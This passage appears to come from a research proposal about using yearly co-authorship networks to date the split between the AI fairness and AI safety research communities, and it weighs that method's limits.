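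If fairness and safety researchers were already as far apart in 2014 as in 2018, the two conference circuits made an existing division visible rather than causing it. If research on interpretability, for instance, connected them until about 2016 and the links then weakened, something in those years separated them. The yearly networks could show whether the links weakened before or after fairness researchers set up their own conference.

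The numbers would be so small that a handful of joint papers could change a year's result. Co-authorship also lags, because two people who meet at a workshop in December may not publish together for a year or two. The study could probably date the split to within a couple of years, but not to a particular meeting.
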